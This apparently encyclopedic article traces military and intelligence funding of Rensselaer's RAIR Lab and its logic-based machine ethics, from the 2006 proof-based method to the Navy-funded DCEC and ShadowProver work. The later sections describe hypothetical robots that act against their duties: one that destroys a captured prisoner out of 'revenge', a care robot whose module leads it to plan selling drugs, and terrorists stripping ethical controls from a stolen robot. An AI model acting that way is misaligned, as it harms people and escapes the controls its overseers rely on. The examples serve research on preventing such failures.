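# US defense funding of the Rensselaer AI and Reasoning Lab

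## The lab, its defense sponsors and its first grants, up to 2012

The Rensselaer AI and Reasoning (RAIR) Lab is a research group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, a private university in Troy, New York. Its director is Selmer Bringsjord, a professor of cognitive science and computer science with a doctorate in philosophy. Since the early 2000s, US military and intelligence agencies have paid for much of the lab's research. Some of it is in machine ethics, the study of how to make machines whose decisions follow ethical principles. The lab's central proposal in this field is a robot that takes an action only after proving that an ethical code permits it. Such a robot would obviously be useful to armed forces, but it is less clear whether the lab took up the idea because of military funding or was already working toward it.

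The lab works in logicist AI. Its researchers write what a system knows as formulas in a formal logic, and the system acts on what it can prove from those formulas. Most current AI instead learns statistical patterns from large amounts of data. According to the lab's web page, *Rensselaer Artificial Intelligence and Reasoning Laboratory*, reasoning unites all of its projects. Bringsjord was already publishing on the place of logic in AI by 1998, before the defense awards described below.

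### The sponsors and their money

The Office of Naval Research (ONR) funds research for the Navy and Marine Corps. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which has a site at Rome, New York, does the same for the Air Force. Its basic research arm is the Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays for high-risk projects for the whole Defense Department. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which Syracuse University describes as an arm of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, funds research for the intelligence agencies. Its predecessors were the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA) and then the Disruptive Technology Office (DTO).

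Agencies of this kind fund universities by grant or by contract. A grant supports research that the researchers have proposed, and they normally publish the results. A contract pays for something the agency wants, such as a study, software or a prototype. Syracuse, for example, received an $11.5 million IARPA contract to develop a web application for intelligence analysts. Defense budgets also separate basic research, which is meant to increase understanding rather than lead to a particular product, from applied research and equipment development. The RAIR Lab has worked under both grants and contracts, but none of its known awards before 2012 paid for a weapon.

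Bringsjord has been principal investigator or co-investigator on more than $27 million in awards, according to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Selmer Bringsjord*. An undated biography, Global Outlook's *Selmer Bringsfjord*, puts the figure above $28 million. Neither total shows how much came from defense sponsors. ExpertFile's *Selmer Bringsjord* lists defense and intelligence agencies among his sponsors, but also the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Luce and Templeton foundations, AT&T, IBM and Apple. The totals may also include the full value of some awards that Bringsjord shared with investigators elsewhere.

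### DARPA and the machine that learns by reading

Rensselaer published the value of one early defense award, a DARPA grant it announced in March 2005 for a project called "Poised-For Learning". The principal investigators were Bringsjord and Konstantine Arkoudas, a research assistant professor of cognitive science. According to the announcement, *Learning and Reading by Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2005), the first year was worth $400,000, and two optional years would bring the total to $1.2 million. The project aimed to build a machine that could read a book, reflect on it, answer questions in English and explain its answers. Bringsjord complained that people credited machines with learning even though the machines could not read.

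Press coverage described hopes for later systems, including a military use that the university's own announcement does not mention. According to ArtsJournal's *A Machine That Learns By Reading*, Bringsjord believed that such machines "might be able to read military plans or manuals" and adjust during battle. A news digest, *Teaching Computers to Reason Is Next Big Test* (2005), includes a forecast of robots that would take in new information in real time, by reading or by listening to spoken instructions.

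The technical work was also remote from any battlefield. In *Reporting On Some Logic-Based Machine Reading Research*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and colleagues (2007) explained the idea with an imaginary reader, Hugh, who studies astronomy from illustrated books. Someone asks Hugh whether every planet inside the asteroid belt is smaller than the sun. He can see from a picture that Mercury, Venus and Mars are. Earth's size is unclear in his mental version of the picture, but he knows that Earth is roughly as big as either Venus or Mars. Either way, Earth is smaller than the sun, so the answer is yes. On the lab's account, Hugh has learned the text if he already has a procedure for producing this argument before anyone asks the question. The term "poised-for" refers to this readiness. The knowledge consists partly of stored diagrams and partly of algorithms ready to construct proofs. The researchers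 wrote such a procedure in Athena, a proof language that Arkoudas had developed earlier.

By 2007 the lab had not yet built a machine that could read books. Its working software accepted only controlled English, a restricted form of the language that translates into logic without ambiguity, and a person had to rewrite ordinary sentences into that form.

It is unclear whether DARPA took up the two optional years. In the 2007 report, Bringsjord and colleagues thanked NSF, DARPA and AFOSR for funding most of their machine-reading research, but gave no amounts or dates. The DARPA funding could therefore have lasted one year or three, and only $400,000 of it can be confirmed. DARPA remained interested in the problem. *Selected Grand Challenges in Cognitive Science* (2005), which the research organization MITRE prepared for DARPA, lists "Reading to Learn" among four challenges with plans for the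 2006 fiscal year. Later, under a DARPA program on machine reading, AFRL awarded much larger contracts to develop working systems: $23.7 million to IBM and $29.7 million to BBN Technologies, as Defense Industry Daily reported.

### Slate and the intelligence agencies

The intelligence agencies ARDA, DTO and IARPA successively funded a more practical project, a program called Slate that helps a person build and check an argument. The lab first worked as a subcontractor to the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, under ARDA's Novel Intelligence from Massive Data program. Support also came through the IKRIS program, and in 2007 Bringsjord and colleagues reported that new DTO grants had just arrived. They did not give the value of any of these awards.

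Work on Slate began in 2003. In *Joshua Taylor*, a page about the developer's own career, Taylor recalls starting on the program as an undergraduate and describes its intended users as members of the intelligence community and students of logic. Rensselaer used it to teach introductory logic. The university owned the program, but in *Slate* (2008), Bringsjord, Taylor and colleagues promised sponsors and general contractors an unrestricted license when the program was officially released.

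A user of Slate lays out statements on a screen and draws arrows from premises to the conclusion they are supposed to support. Slate passes the argument to automated theorem provers, programs that search for a formal proof. If the conclusion follows, Slate attaches the proof. If it does not, Slate may display a countermodel, a possible situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Few real arguments are conclusive, so users can also grade evidence and inferences on a nine-point scale from "Certainly False" to "Certain", and Slate carries the grades through to the conclusion.

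A practice case that Bringsjord wrote for ARDA shows what the sponsor had in mind. It concerns the theft of well-loggers, instruments that can contain enough radioactive material for a "dirty bomb". An analyst receives 14 premises and a table of further information, and must justify one of 12 recommendations to superiors who could order aggressive police action.

The lab tested Slate on 40 Rensselaer undergraduates, half using the program and half using pencil and paper. In the hardest problem, exactly one of two statements was true: "if there is a king in the hand, there is an ace" and "if there isn't a king in the hand, there is an ace". The hand cannot contain an ace, because one of the statements must be false, and an if-then statement is false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false. Most people conclude that there is an ace. With Slate, 75 percent of the students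 got this right, against 11 percent without it, though they took longer (7.3 minutes on average against 4.5). The effect is large, but the puzzle is well suited to a theorem prover, and the result is weak evidence about intelligence work, where much of the difficulty lies in doubtful premises. Bringsjord and colleagues themselves called for more experiments.

The sponsor of Slate, the lab's argument checker, needed better-argued intelligence reports. IARPA has since pursued the same goal through *REASON*, a program to strengthen the evidence and reasoning in analysts' drafts. Slate did not deal with ethics or robots, but the lab soon found a second use for it.

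### Deontic logic and the 2006 method

*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) is the earliest of the lab's machine-ethics papers with a clear defense acknowledgment. It acknowledges partial support from a grant from AFRL's Rome site but doesn't give the grant's amount or purpose. The third author, Paul Bello, had been Bringsjord's graduate student, according to Academic Tree's *Selmer Bringsjord*. He was later the ONR program officer for a Navy award to the lab (Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, *Rensselaer Professors Part of Team Funded To Teach Robots Right From Wrong*, 2014).

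The method rests on deontic logic, a logic with operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. Its standard version adds one operator to ordinary logic. Ought(P) means that P ought to be the case. The other notions follow from it: P is forbidden if Ought(not P) holds, and Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015), in *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, define P as permitted if Ought(not P) does not hold. Two axioms do most of the work:

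- If Ought(P → Q) and Ought(P), then Ought(Q).
- If Ought(P), then it is not the case that Ought(not P).

Standard deontic logic does not represent who acts, so it can express that a patient ought to receive medication but not that a particular robot ought to give it. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore used a logic from the philosopher John Horty, for which Yuko Murakami had supplied axioms. This logic has separate operators for "agent *a* sees to it that P" and "agent *a* ought to see to it that P".

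Human overseers first choose an ethical code, which may be utilitarian, Kantian, religious or a mixture. The researchers declared no preference, and gave the example of a hospital that regulates doses of painkillers on utilitarian grounds but mercy killing by strict duties. Specialists then translate the code from English into formulas, and add general truths about time, events and actions, along with facts about the robot's workplace, such as the hospital's floor plan. These formulas make up the theory from which the robot reasons. Before the robot takes any meaningful action, there must be a proof from the theory that the action is at least permissible, and the proof must be convertible into plain English for the overseers. The robot must also do whatever the code makes obligatory, except when duties tie or conflict.

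When the software finds no verdict, the robot stops, and people work through the question with an interactive reasoning system. The researchers proposed two systems for this purpose, Slate and Athena. Slate was developed with intelligence money, while the Air Force paid for part of the work on the method itself.

They insisted on proof mainly as a basis for trust. Engineers usually rely on software that performs well in many tests, but those tests do not guarantee that it will work in the next case. A proof gives that guarantee if its premises are true. This condition matters a good deal for a robot, because its premises include facts about its surroundings, and the 2006 method does not address how it would learn them.

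### The intensive-care example

The researchers set their example in an imagined hospital in 2020, where two robots, R1 and R2, work overnight in an intensive care unit. R1 looks after patient H1, who is on life support but likely to recover. R2 looks after H2, who is in fair condition but in severe pain and needs a very costly drug. R1 could wrongly end H1's life support without authorization, to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists, and R2 could wrongly delay H2's medication to save the hospital money.

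Any of four ethical codes could govern the pair. J is a harsh utilitarian code for R1, and J* extends it to R2. O is closer to common sense and covers only R2, while O* extends it to R1. The researchers ranked proper care for both patients as the best outcome, late medication alone as bad, the end of life support alone as worse, and both together as worst. The software then searched for a proof of the best outcome, using each code in turn as a premise.

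| Code | R1 ought to | R2 ought to | Best outcome provable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | end life support | (no rule) | No |
| J* | end life support | delay medication | No |
| O | (no rule) | give medication on time | No |
| O* | maintain life support | give medication on time | Yes |

Code O fails because, although R2 behaves well under it, nothing in the code stops R1 from ending H1's life, so the best outcome cannot be proved. Under O*, both robots have the right duties. The proof then adds the premise that the robots fulfil every "stringent" obligation, meaning one that they are obligated to make obligatory. With that premise, it follows that R1 maintains life support, R2 delivers the drug and the best outcome results.

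Outside researchers later reproduced the result. Furbach and colleagues restated the example, with slight changes, in standard deontic logic and gave it to their theorem prover, Hyper. They added two statements to the theory, that O* is in force and that something other than the best outcome is permitted. Hyper took about 2.6 seconds to show that the two could not both be true, and only O* passed this test.

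The logic is therefore sound, but the example has only two actions, and O* prescribes exactly the pair that the researchers had ranked best. The proof also assumes that the robots do what they ought to do, and an engineer would still have to show that a physical robot meets that condition.

Bringsjord and colleagues discussed three difficulties of their own. The most serious arises when somebody has already done wrong. They illustrated it with a paradox from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who had been Bringsjord's doctoral adviser. Jones ought to perform a lifesaving operation. It ought to be that if Jones operates, Jones tells the patient beforehand. If Jones does not operate, Jones ought not to tell the patient so. Jones does not operate. These four statements could easily all be true, yet the first two imply that Jones ought to tell the patient and the last two imply that Jones ought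 not to. The second axiom above rules out having both obligations. A robot reasoning in standard deontic logic would therefore reach a contradiction as soon as a human colleague failed in a duty. The researchers said they were working on logics that avoid this.

Speed was another worry, because richer logics make proofs slower to find. The researchers expected a robot's whole theory to stay below about four million formulas, a size they thought existing provers could handle. But the logic in the example was too weak to express Asimov's rule that a robot may not harm a human being, and the lab later built a richer one, the Deontic Cognitive Event Calculus (DCEC). Finally, the method does not work where people cannot formulate a code, and in such cases the researchers advised against deploying robots in life-or-death situations.

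### From the hospital to the battlefield

This work mentioned war from the start, but not as its main example. The 2006 paper opens with hospital robots before turning to robots "already finding their way onto the battlefield". It notes that a code for warfare would have to forbid harm to non-combatants, except perhaps in very special cases, and that the robot would need a formal vocabulary for actions in battle, but it develops neither the code nor the vocabulary. In a talk the same year, *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, Bringsjord (2006) listed the battlefield first among places where robots would soon work, ahead of hospitals and law enforcement, and then presented the same intensive-care example. Bringsjord told the audience that logic was "our only hope", whereas the paper allows that some other approach might succeed.

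Both reflect a fear of powerful machines that behave immorally, which the computer scientist Bill Joy had described in 2000 in a widely read essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". That fear is as much civilian as military. The method can be moved from a hospital ward to a war zone by replacing the code and the facts and keeping the logic. An Air Force sponsor could therefore value the work without asking for a military example, and nothing in the paper indicates that AFRL asked for one.

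By 2009, after its first Air Force and DARPA money but before the Navy's grant, the lab had taken up ethics for armed robots. That year Bringsjord, Taylor and colleagues described an approach to robots that could reason about logical systems as well as within them. Their example of what such systems might express was a code of conduct for "warfighting robots". A later chapter by Bringsjord and Taylor introduced a logic for divine-command ethics, in which right and wrong depend on what God commands. According to the abstract that Taylor reproduces, the logic was eventually meant to regulate a real warfighting robot. Neither work's abstract names a sponsor.

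## The Navy's grant for morally competent robots, from 2012

The Navy made its grant to the RAIR Lab and its partners around the time the Defense Department issued its first public rules for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, on November 21, 2012. According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), no country had previously announced a policy on fully autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without human intervention.

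The main requirement in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), as the directive is titled, is that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three kinds of system can go through the ordinary approval process:

- Semi-autonomous weapons may use lethal force against targets that a human operator has selected. If an unmanned one loses contact with its operator, it may not choose new targets.
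- Autonomous weapons under human supervision may defend manned bases and vehicles against attacks that are very fast or very numerous, but they may not select people as targets.
- Autonomous weapons may use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic attack, against equipment.

Anything else, including a robot that picks out and kills people by itself, needs approval from two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first before formal development and again before it enters service. The directive is therefore not a ban, although Patrick Tucker called it one in *Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals*. It does not apply to unarmed robots. The department issued a revised version in 2023.

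### Earlier military money for robot ethics

Defense agencies were paying for research on the ethics of military robots well before the directive. According to McNally's *Seeking the ethical robot* (2014), Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, began work on ethical robots in 2006 with a Defense Department grant. Arkin said in a lecture, quoted in WORLD's *Teaching U.S. military robots right from wrong*, that his group used deontic logic to turn the Geneva Conventions into constraints on what a robot may do. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello used the same family of logics in 2006 for their hospital robots.

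ONR then funded a study at California Polytechnic State University, under two awards, which produced the report *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008). Lin, Bekey and Abney concentrated on lethal robots because these were the most contentious. Following Arkin, they wanted a robot that would break the laws of war less often than human soldiers do, not one that always makes the right decision. They considered this standard low but important.

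Lin and colleagues also worried about public opinion. Makers of genetically modified food had ignored the risks until the public reacted, and the backlash had hindered the technology. The Pentagon's plan for unmanned systems up to 2032 did not contain the word "ethics", even though Congress wanted a third of ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. The Navy thus had practical reasons to study robot ethics, and these reasons did not depend on any particular theory of morality.

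### What the Navy asked for

ONR had already posted a call for MURI proposals when the directive appeared. The call went out on August 20, 2012, according to ONR's *Broad Agency Announcements*. MURI is a Defense Department program that gives large, multi-year grants to university teams from several fields. One of the call's 23 topics was "Computational Foundations of Moral Cognition". Paul Bello, Bringsjord's former student and a co-author of the 2006 method, was the ONR official in charge of that topic.

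In its full call, *Fiscal Year (FY) 2013 Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program*, the Office of Naval Research (ONR) sought to improve cognitive architectures, which are computational theories of how the human mind represents things and reasons about them. ONR wanted the improved architectures to make commonsense moral judgments and explain them, especially where formal rules such as the rules of warfare leave more than one course of action open. Researchers had to demonstrate their results. ONR suggested scenarios with wounded teammates, such as damage control aboard a ship or the evacuation of casualties from the front line, but none that involved firing a weapon.

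ONR also had an "intense interest" in whether people would trust a machine more if it reproduced some of the variation in human moral judgment and gave commonsense explanations. The comparison was with a machine that applied a strict utilitarian calculation or a similarly strict set of "permissions, obligations and forbiddances". The 2006 method gives a robot something very like such a set, so ONR was treating the lab's earlier approach, or a similar one, as the one to improve on.

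Bello explained the thinking behind the program at a meeting of EUCog, a European research network on cognitive systems, held at the University of Sussex on October 23 and 24, 2013 (EUCog 2013). Audience posts on EUCog's page for the talk, *Moral Machines in the Military Sphere*, date it to October 24. In the slides, Bello wrote that the research "responds directly" to Directive 3000.09. Bello described existing work as "point solutions" that formalized regulations, rules of engagement or the law of armed conflict, and wrote that none of it showed general moral competence or common sense. Bello named no one, but the description fits Arkin's constraints well. Bello called instead for a systematic study of moral concepts, emotions, explanation and reasoning, with help from psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers.

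Bello wrote that targeting should not be the focus. The slides list other military activities of interest, including disaster relief, search and rescue, surveillance and medical robotics. Bello also saw no foreseeable plan to remove humans from decisions about lethal force.

The call is less closely connected to the directive than "directly" suggests. ONR posted it three months before the department issued the directive, although Bello may have known that a policy was coming. The directive requires human judgment, thorough testing and controls that operators can understand. It does not require machines to have moral judgment of their own, and its exemption for unarmed robots covers most of the rescue and medical machines on Bello's list. The closest similarity is that the directive requires weapons to give operators "traceable feedback on system status" and ONR wanted robots that could explain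 their decisions.

Bello gave Tucker a broader reason in 2014. He said that Google's self-driving cars were already legal in several states while researchers were "playing catch-up" on the ethical and legal questions, and that ONR did not want to be equally unprepared in a military setting where lives were at stake.

### The selection, the money and the team

ONR expected to spend no more than $1.5 million a year on average on this topic for five years, the last two of them optional, and to support at most six faculty members. The work had to be unclassified basic research. Four criteria counted equally: scientific merit, the potential to advance understanding, possible interest to the Defense Department, and the investigators' qualifications. Facilities, links with other defense research, and realistic costs counted for less.

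Applicants could first submit a four-page outline, which the topic chief reviewed alone or as head of a panel. Panel members had to sign a conflict-of-interest statement. The program officer and other government scientists did the technical evaluation of full proposals, and senior defense officials then recommended which to fund.

On May 31, 2013, the Department of Defense reported in *Department of Defense Announces Basic Research Awards* that the Army and Navy had received 43 full proposals in 16 topics and chosen 15 of the proposals for awards totaling $105 million. The robot-morality project was probably one of the 15, since it matches a topic from that year's call and is not among the following year's winners in the Department of Defense's *FY2014 Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI)*.

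Bello's ties to the lab continued after the award. The RAIR Lab lists two 2015 papers that Bello wrote with Bringsjord and others, one on consciousness and control in moral robots and one on how a machine can work out what is relevant in a sentence. At the time, Bello was overseeing the grant for the Navy while writing papers with people it supported. Under the published rules, the topic chief and the program officer had a role in evaluating proposals. It is unclear from the rules whether Bello assessed this team's proposal or stood aside, or how many competitors it had, so they are not enough to determine whether the relationship affected the result.

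The grant itself dates from 2014, according to Tufts University's *Moral Competence in Computational Architectures for Robots*, and its number is N00014-14-1-0144. Tucker reported its value as $7.5 million over five years, the maximum under the call. That sum was for the whole team, and the universities' announcements do not give Rensselaer's share.

Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts, led the project. Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, and Bringsjord were co-principal investigators. Bringsjord's Rensselaer colleagues Naveen Govindarajulu, a postdoctoral researcher, and Mei Si, an expert in computational models of emotion, also took part. John Mikhail of Georgetown and Joshua Knobe of Yale were consultants.

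Malle's group studied how moral competence works in people, collected the words people use for norms and blame, and planned to test the finished robots with human volunteers. *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2015) divided moral competence into five elements: a system of norms, a moral vocabulary, moral judgment and the emotions that go with it, decision and action, and communication. Scheutz's group was to build the results into DIARC, its existing software architecture for robots, so that a robot could override its own planned actions on moral grounds.

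Bringsjord's group supplied the formal logic and planned a hierarchy of reasoning systems. The fastest would only flag situations that raised an ethical question, using methods inspired by IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The next would combine deduction with analogy, and the higher levels would use slower and more expressive logics. The system would also produce proofs and arguments to justify its decisions to people.

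The 2006 method had left hard cases to people, but in the Navy project the robot was to do the deeper reasoning itself, because it might face situations nobody had foreseen. The Navy's interest in autonomy thus pushed the lab toward giving the robot more of the moral reasoning, although the approach was still based on logic and proof.

### The robot medic and "the world of war"

The universities announced the grant on May 9, 2014. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and *Teaching robots right from wrong* (2014), a joint release that Tufts issued, used the same example. A robot medic is carrying urgently needed medication to a field hospital under orders when it meets a Marine with a broken thigh bone, and it must decide whether to stop and help. If it stops, it determines that the Marine could die of internal bleeding unless it applies traction, a steady pull on the leg. It must then decide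 whether it is permitted to inflict the intense pain that traction will cause.

The question about pain is easier, since human medics often hurt patients to save them. Deciding whether to stop is harder because an order conflicts with a duty to help, and the robot may not know how many patients at the hospital are waiting for the drugs. The scenario closely follows the Navy's call, which mentioned wounded teammates and casualties at the front. Unlike in the lab's 2006 hospital example, the patient was a Marine, but the robot's job was still medical care.

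The partners' descriptions of the project differed. In Rensselaer's release, Bringsjord argues that a robot needs deeper reasoning on board because no finite set of rules can anticipate every scenario "in the world of war". The joint release has the same quotation without those five words. It is unclear whether someone cut them from one version or added them to the other. In an interview with Brown's Kevin Stacey, Malle gave only civilian examples: a rescue robot choosing between voices in earthquake rubble, a medical robot whose patient begs for more morphine, and a car whose drunk owner wants to take the wheel to get a sick child to the hospital.

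The releases also differ in substance. Rensselaer's describes the unsolved problem as how to put "correct moral reasoning and decision-making" into mathematical form, while the joint release describes it as scientists' not having established what constitutes morality in humans. A robot that reasons correctly could decide differently from one that reasons as people do, because people's moral judgments are sometimes wrong. Malle told Stacey that building a single "moral module" into a robot would be a grave mistake, and he expected a network of processes that included perception and learning. The lab's logic could be at most one part of such a network.

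### The dispute over moral military robots

The announcement came just before a debate at the United Nations between Arkin and Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and prominent critic of armed drones. Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, was calling for a moratorium on lethal autonomous robots. Both men in the debate knew the Navy's interest in the subject well. Lin and colleagues had thanked them for discussions that helped with the 2008 report.

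Sharkey told Tucker that the project would not produce a moral robot. Sharkey argued that morality requires moral agency, and that a moral agent must understand others and know "what it means to suffer". A robot with ethical rules installed "won't really care", Sharkey said, and will follow its designer's idea of ethics.

Wendell Wallach, who chaired a study group on technology and ethics at Yale, offered a way around this objection by distinguishing three levels of morality. A robot has operational morality if its designers can foresee every situation and program a suitable response. It needs functional morality when its designers cannot always predict the situations it will enter and it must do some ethical reasoning itself. Full moral agency goes beyond both. The Navy's medic needs only functional morality, so the project could succeed without the full moral agency that Sharkey thinks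 impossible.

Malle and Scheutz similarly wrote that if a machine minimizes other people's pain by carefully considering their situation and feelings, few people would insist that it does not act morally, even though it feels nothing. This is a prediction about what people will accept, and it leaves open whether the machine is moral. The lab had already proposed in 2006 that robots follow a designer's ethics, with human overseers choosing the ethical code. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether such a robot deserves to be called moral. Sharkey's point matters more if a robot has to understand suffering to judge unfamiliar cases well, because the Navy wanted it to handle such cases.

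In earlier work and other talks, Arkin defended ethical military robots by comparing them with soldiers. In a 2007 paper that Tucker quotes, he doubted that a robot could be perfectly ethical in battle but was convinced that it could do better than people. Critics replied that a lethal robot might make a fatal mistake in too many situations. Arkin answered that, by default, a robot should not shoot at anything it cannot identify. In September 2014 he told Army researchers that machines would not have human moral reasoning any time soon, and recommended using them for narrow tasks such as clearing rooms and guarding perimeters.

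The default rule is sensible for a weapon, because holding fire is usually the safer mistake. It doesn't help the robot medic, which may let the Marine die if it does nothing. Arkin's argument therefore supports armed robots with tight constraints better than it supports the Navy's project. In comments that WORLD reported, Bello argued for going further because rules of engagement and humanitarian law are explicit but leave gray areas in which people rely on "moral common sense".

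Sharkey also objected to what the military might do with the results. Sharkey thought the example of helping wounded soldiers "a good one", but would find it "deeply troubling" if the military extended such a system to weapons that decide whom to kill. Bello told Tucker that the systems ONR had in mind would be used much more widely in first response, rescue and medicine, but that "we can't take the idea of in-theater robots completely off the table". A robot in a theater of war need not be armed, and the robot medic is not. But Bello's answer met the objection only in part, because it did not rule out armed robots.

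The directive did not rule this out either, since senior officials could approve exceptions and the department could change the policy without asking Congress. The technology would not be much of an obstacle, because the lab's logic can work with a military code as well as a medical one. The team planned to release much of its reasoning and language software as open source, so it would have little control over who adapted it or for what purpose.

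## What the lab built under the Navy's grant, 2014 to 2020

Rensselaer's part of the Navy project was to give a robot a formal way of reasoning about its duties. The lab published the main results between 2014 and 2019, including examples about enemy prisoners and runaway trolleys.

### The four layers

*Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2015) describes the planned hierarchy of reasoning systems as a four-layer "ethical stack". DIARC, the robot software from Tufts, would call on the stack when a situation seemed to raise an ethical question.

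The first layer, U, follows the design of UIMA, the framework that IBM's Watson runs on. It stores information in a simple format that a computer can process quickly, and it decides only whether the situation needs deliberate ethical reasoning. If so, the second layer looks for an earlier decision in a similar situation and reasons from it by analogy. When that gives no confident answer, the third layer reasons in DCEC, the lab's logic for what agents know, intend and ought to do. The fourth layer adds conditional logic, which can express what would have happened in other circumstances, as in "If Jones had been more empathetic, Smith would have thrived." Ordinary if-then statements in logic cannot express this, because they are true whenever the "if" part is false, which would make every claim of this kind true.

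The arrangement saves time because most of what a robot does is ethically trivial. But if the first layer doesn't detect a problem, the slower logics never run.

### DCEC and ShadowProver

DCEC is built on the event calculus, an existing logic for how events change the world. Its formulas state which events happen, which conditions they start or end, and when each condition holds. The lab added operators for the states of mind and duties of an agent:

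- K(a, t, φ) means that agent *a* knows at time *t* that φ is true.
- B, D, I and P work in the same way for belief, desire, intention and perception.
- O(a, t, φ, χ) means that at time *t*, if φ is true, *a* ought to do χ.

Since φ can contain operators, the logic can express one agent's beliefs about another's. *Strength Factors* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) gives the example "John believes now that Mary perceived that it was raining", which is written B(john, now, P(mary, t, holds(raining, t))), where *t* is some earlier time.

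Rules of inference give the operators their meaning. An agent knows what it perceives and believes what it knows, and whatever it knows is true. Under another rule, an agent intends to act on an obligation if it has the obligation, believes that it has it, and believes that the relevant circumstances hold. A robot's "desire" or "intention" in this sense is a formula that its software stores or can prove, and need not involve feeling.

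The operator O also addresses the contradictions that arise in standard deontic logic when a duty is neglected. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) states that tying each obligation to its circumstances blocks the standard list of these contradictions.

Ordinary theorem provers cannot safely handle formulas of this kind. Suppose Moe is the owner of the knife, and an agent knows that the killer is the owner of the knife but does not know that Moe is the killer. A prover for first-order logic, the standard logic of objects and their properties, may replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" wherever it appears. It would then derive that the agent knows that Moe is the killer, which contradicts the premises.

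ShadowProver avoids the mistake by hiding such formulas from the ordinary prover. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, set out the procedure for a small part of DCEC:

1. Replace each formula that begins with an operator such as K or B with a single opaque symbol, its "shadow".
2. Give the result to SNARK, an existing first-order prover. If SNARK finds a proof, stop.
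3. Otherwise, apply the rules for the operators to the original formulas, reason forward inside each agent's beliefs, and add whatever follows.
4. Start again with the larger set. If step 3 produced nothing new, report failure.

One of their examples starts from two premises, that John believes he is happy and that he believes he is smiling. The goal is to prove that John believes he is both. On the first pass, SNARK treats the three statements as unrelated symbols and finds no proof. ShadowProver then combines the two beliefs and adds the result to the premises, and the goal follows at once.

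The lab released ShadowProver as open-source software. As of 2019, the researchers had not yet proved that its procedure never yields a false conclusion and never misses a valid one.

### A robot that resists revenge

The lab demonstrated an early result at a conference in Chicago on May 23 and 24, 2014, two weeks after the universities announced the grant, so it must have begun the work before the announcement. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute had promised two robots, one that gives in to the temptation of revenge and one that resists it and "does no violence".

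In *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2014) wrote about akrasia, the philosophical term for weakness of will. They imagined a robot working with American soldiers that knows it ought not to torture or execute enemy prisoners, but does so anyway. They also appealed to sponsors, warning that the future might hold such robots unless somebody supported and deployed the engineering they recommended.

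Their definition has eight conditions, reproduced in the lecture slides *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* (Bringsjord and Giancola, 2019). The agent believes it ought to do one thing but desires to do another, and it knows that doing the second rules out the first. The desire overrides the belief, and the agent does the forbidden thing because of the desire. Afterwards it believes that it should have done its duty. In the logic, the agent acts because of the desire if the prover can derive the action with the desire among the premises but not without it. Overriding was harder to formalize. The formal version requires only that the agent intends the forbidden act and does not intend the obligatory one, and the researchers admitted that they despaired of expressing the accompanying surge of human emotion in mathematics.

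In the demonstration, a small humanoid Nao robot named Robert has orders to detain enemy robots called "sparkbots" without harming them. Sparkbots have knocked Robert over before, and the researchers assume that this has left Robert with a lasting desire to destroy them. Robert captures one. In the first sequence, Robert proves that it ought not to destroy the prisoner, then destroys it anyway. In the second, the ethical stack controls Robert, and the prisoner survives.

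The researchers wrote the desire for revenge into the scenario, but they explained how something similar might arise by accident. Robert began as a rescue robot with a module for self-defense. Its handlers later added a module for managing detainees, which they believed was free of problems. Each module can be harmless alone, but the two together can lead the robot to attack a prisoner. This is a realistic engineering fault whether or not a robot can want revenge. The test was easy in another respect, because Robert's orders agreed with its moral duty. The sequences do not cover a robot whose commander orders it to harm the prisoner.

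### Ethics in the operating system

Checking each module separately will not find faults that arise between modules. In 2015, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord proposed putting an "ethical substrate" in every robot's operating system, above the sensors and motors and below the higher-level software. Every planned action would have to pass through it, and ideally every change to the robot's software would too.

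The main story is a civilian one, set in 2084, when a health company adds an empathy module to robots that care for the dying. One robot's patient has leukemia and a six-year-old daughter who will be left destitute. The robot comes across a television drama about a chemistry teacher with cancer who makes and sells methamphetamine to provide for his family, and the module decides that the robot should do the same.

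The researchers turned a version of this into a proof. The empathy module obliges the robot to take care of the patient's needs. The patient needs money, so the robot must get money to give. It can do so only by selling drugs or through some legal activity, and no legal activity is open to it. But selling drugs is illegal, and the designers have forbidden illegal acts. Each module passes when checked separately, but SNARK finds the contradiction when the substrate combines the contents of the modules and the robot. The operating system can then reject the new module or look for the smallest change that removes the conflict. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord described the lab's own 2006 method as the weaker kind of checking, which examines modules one at a time.

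In a second, shorter story, NATO has fitted all its robots with excellent ethical controls, but has installed them above the operating system. Terrorists steal a robot, remove the controls and use it for their own purposes. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord compared such controls to a car's speed limiter, which an owner can disable without making the car harder to drive. They expected the incentive to remove the controls from a military robot to be much greater.

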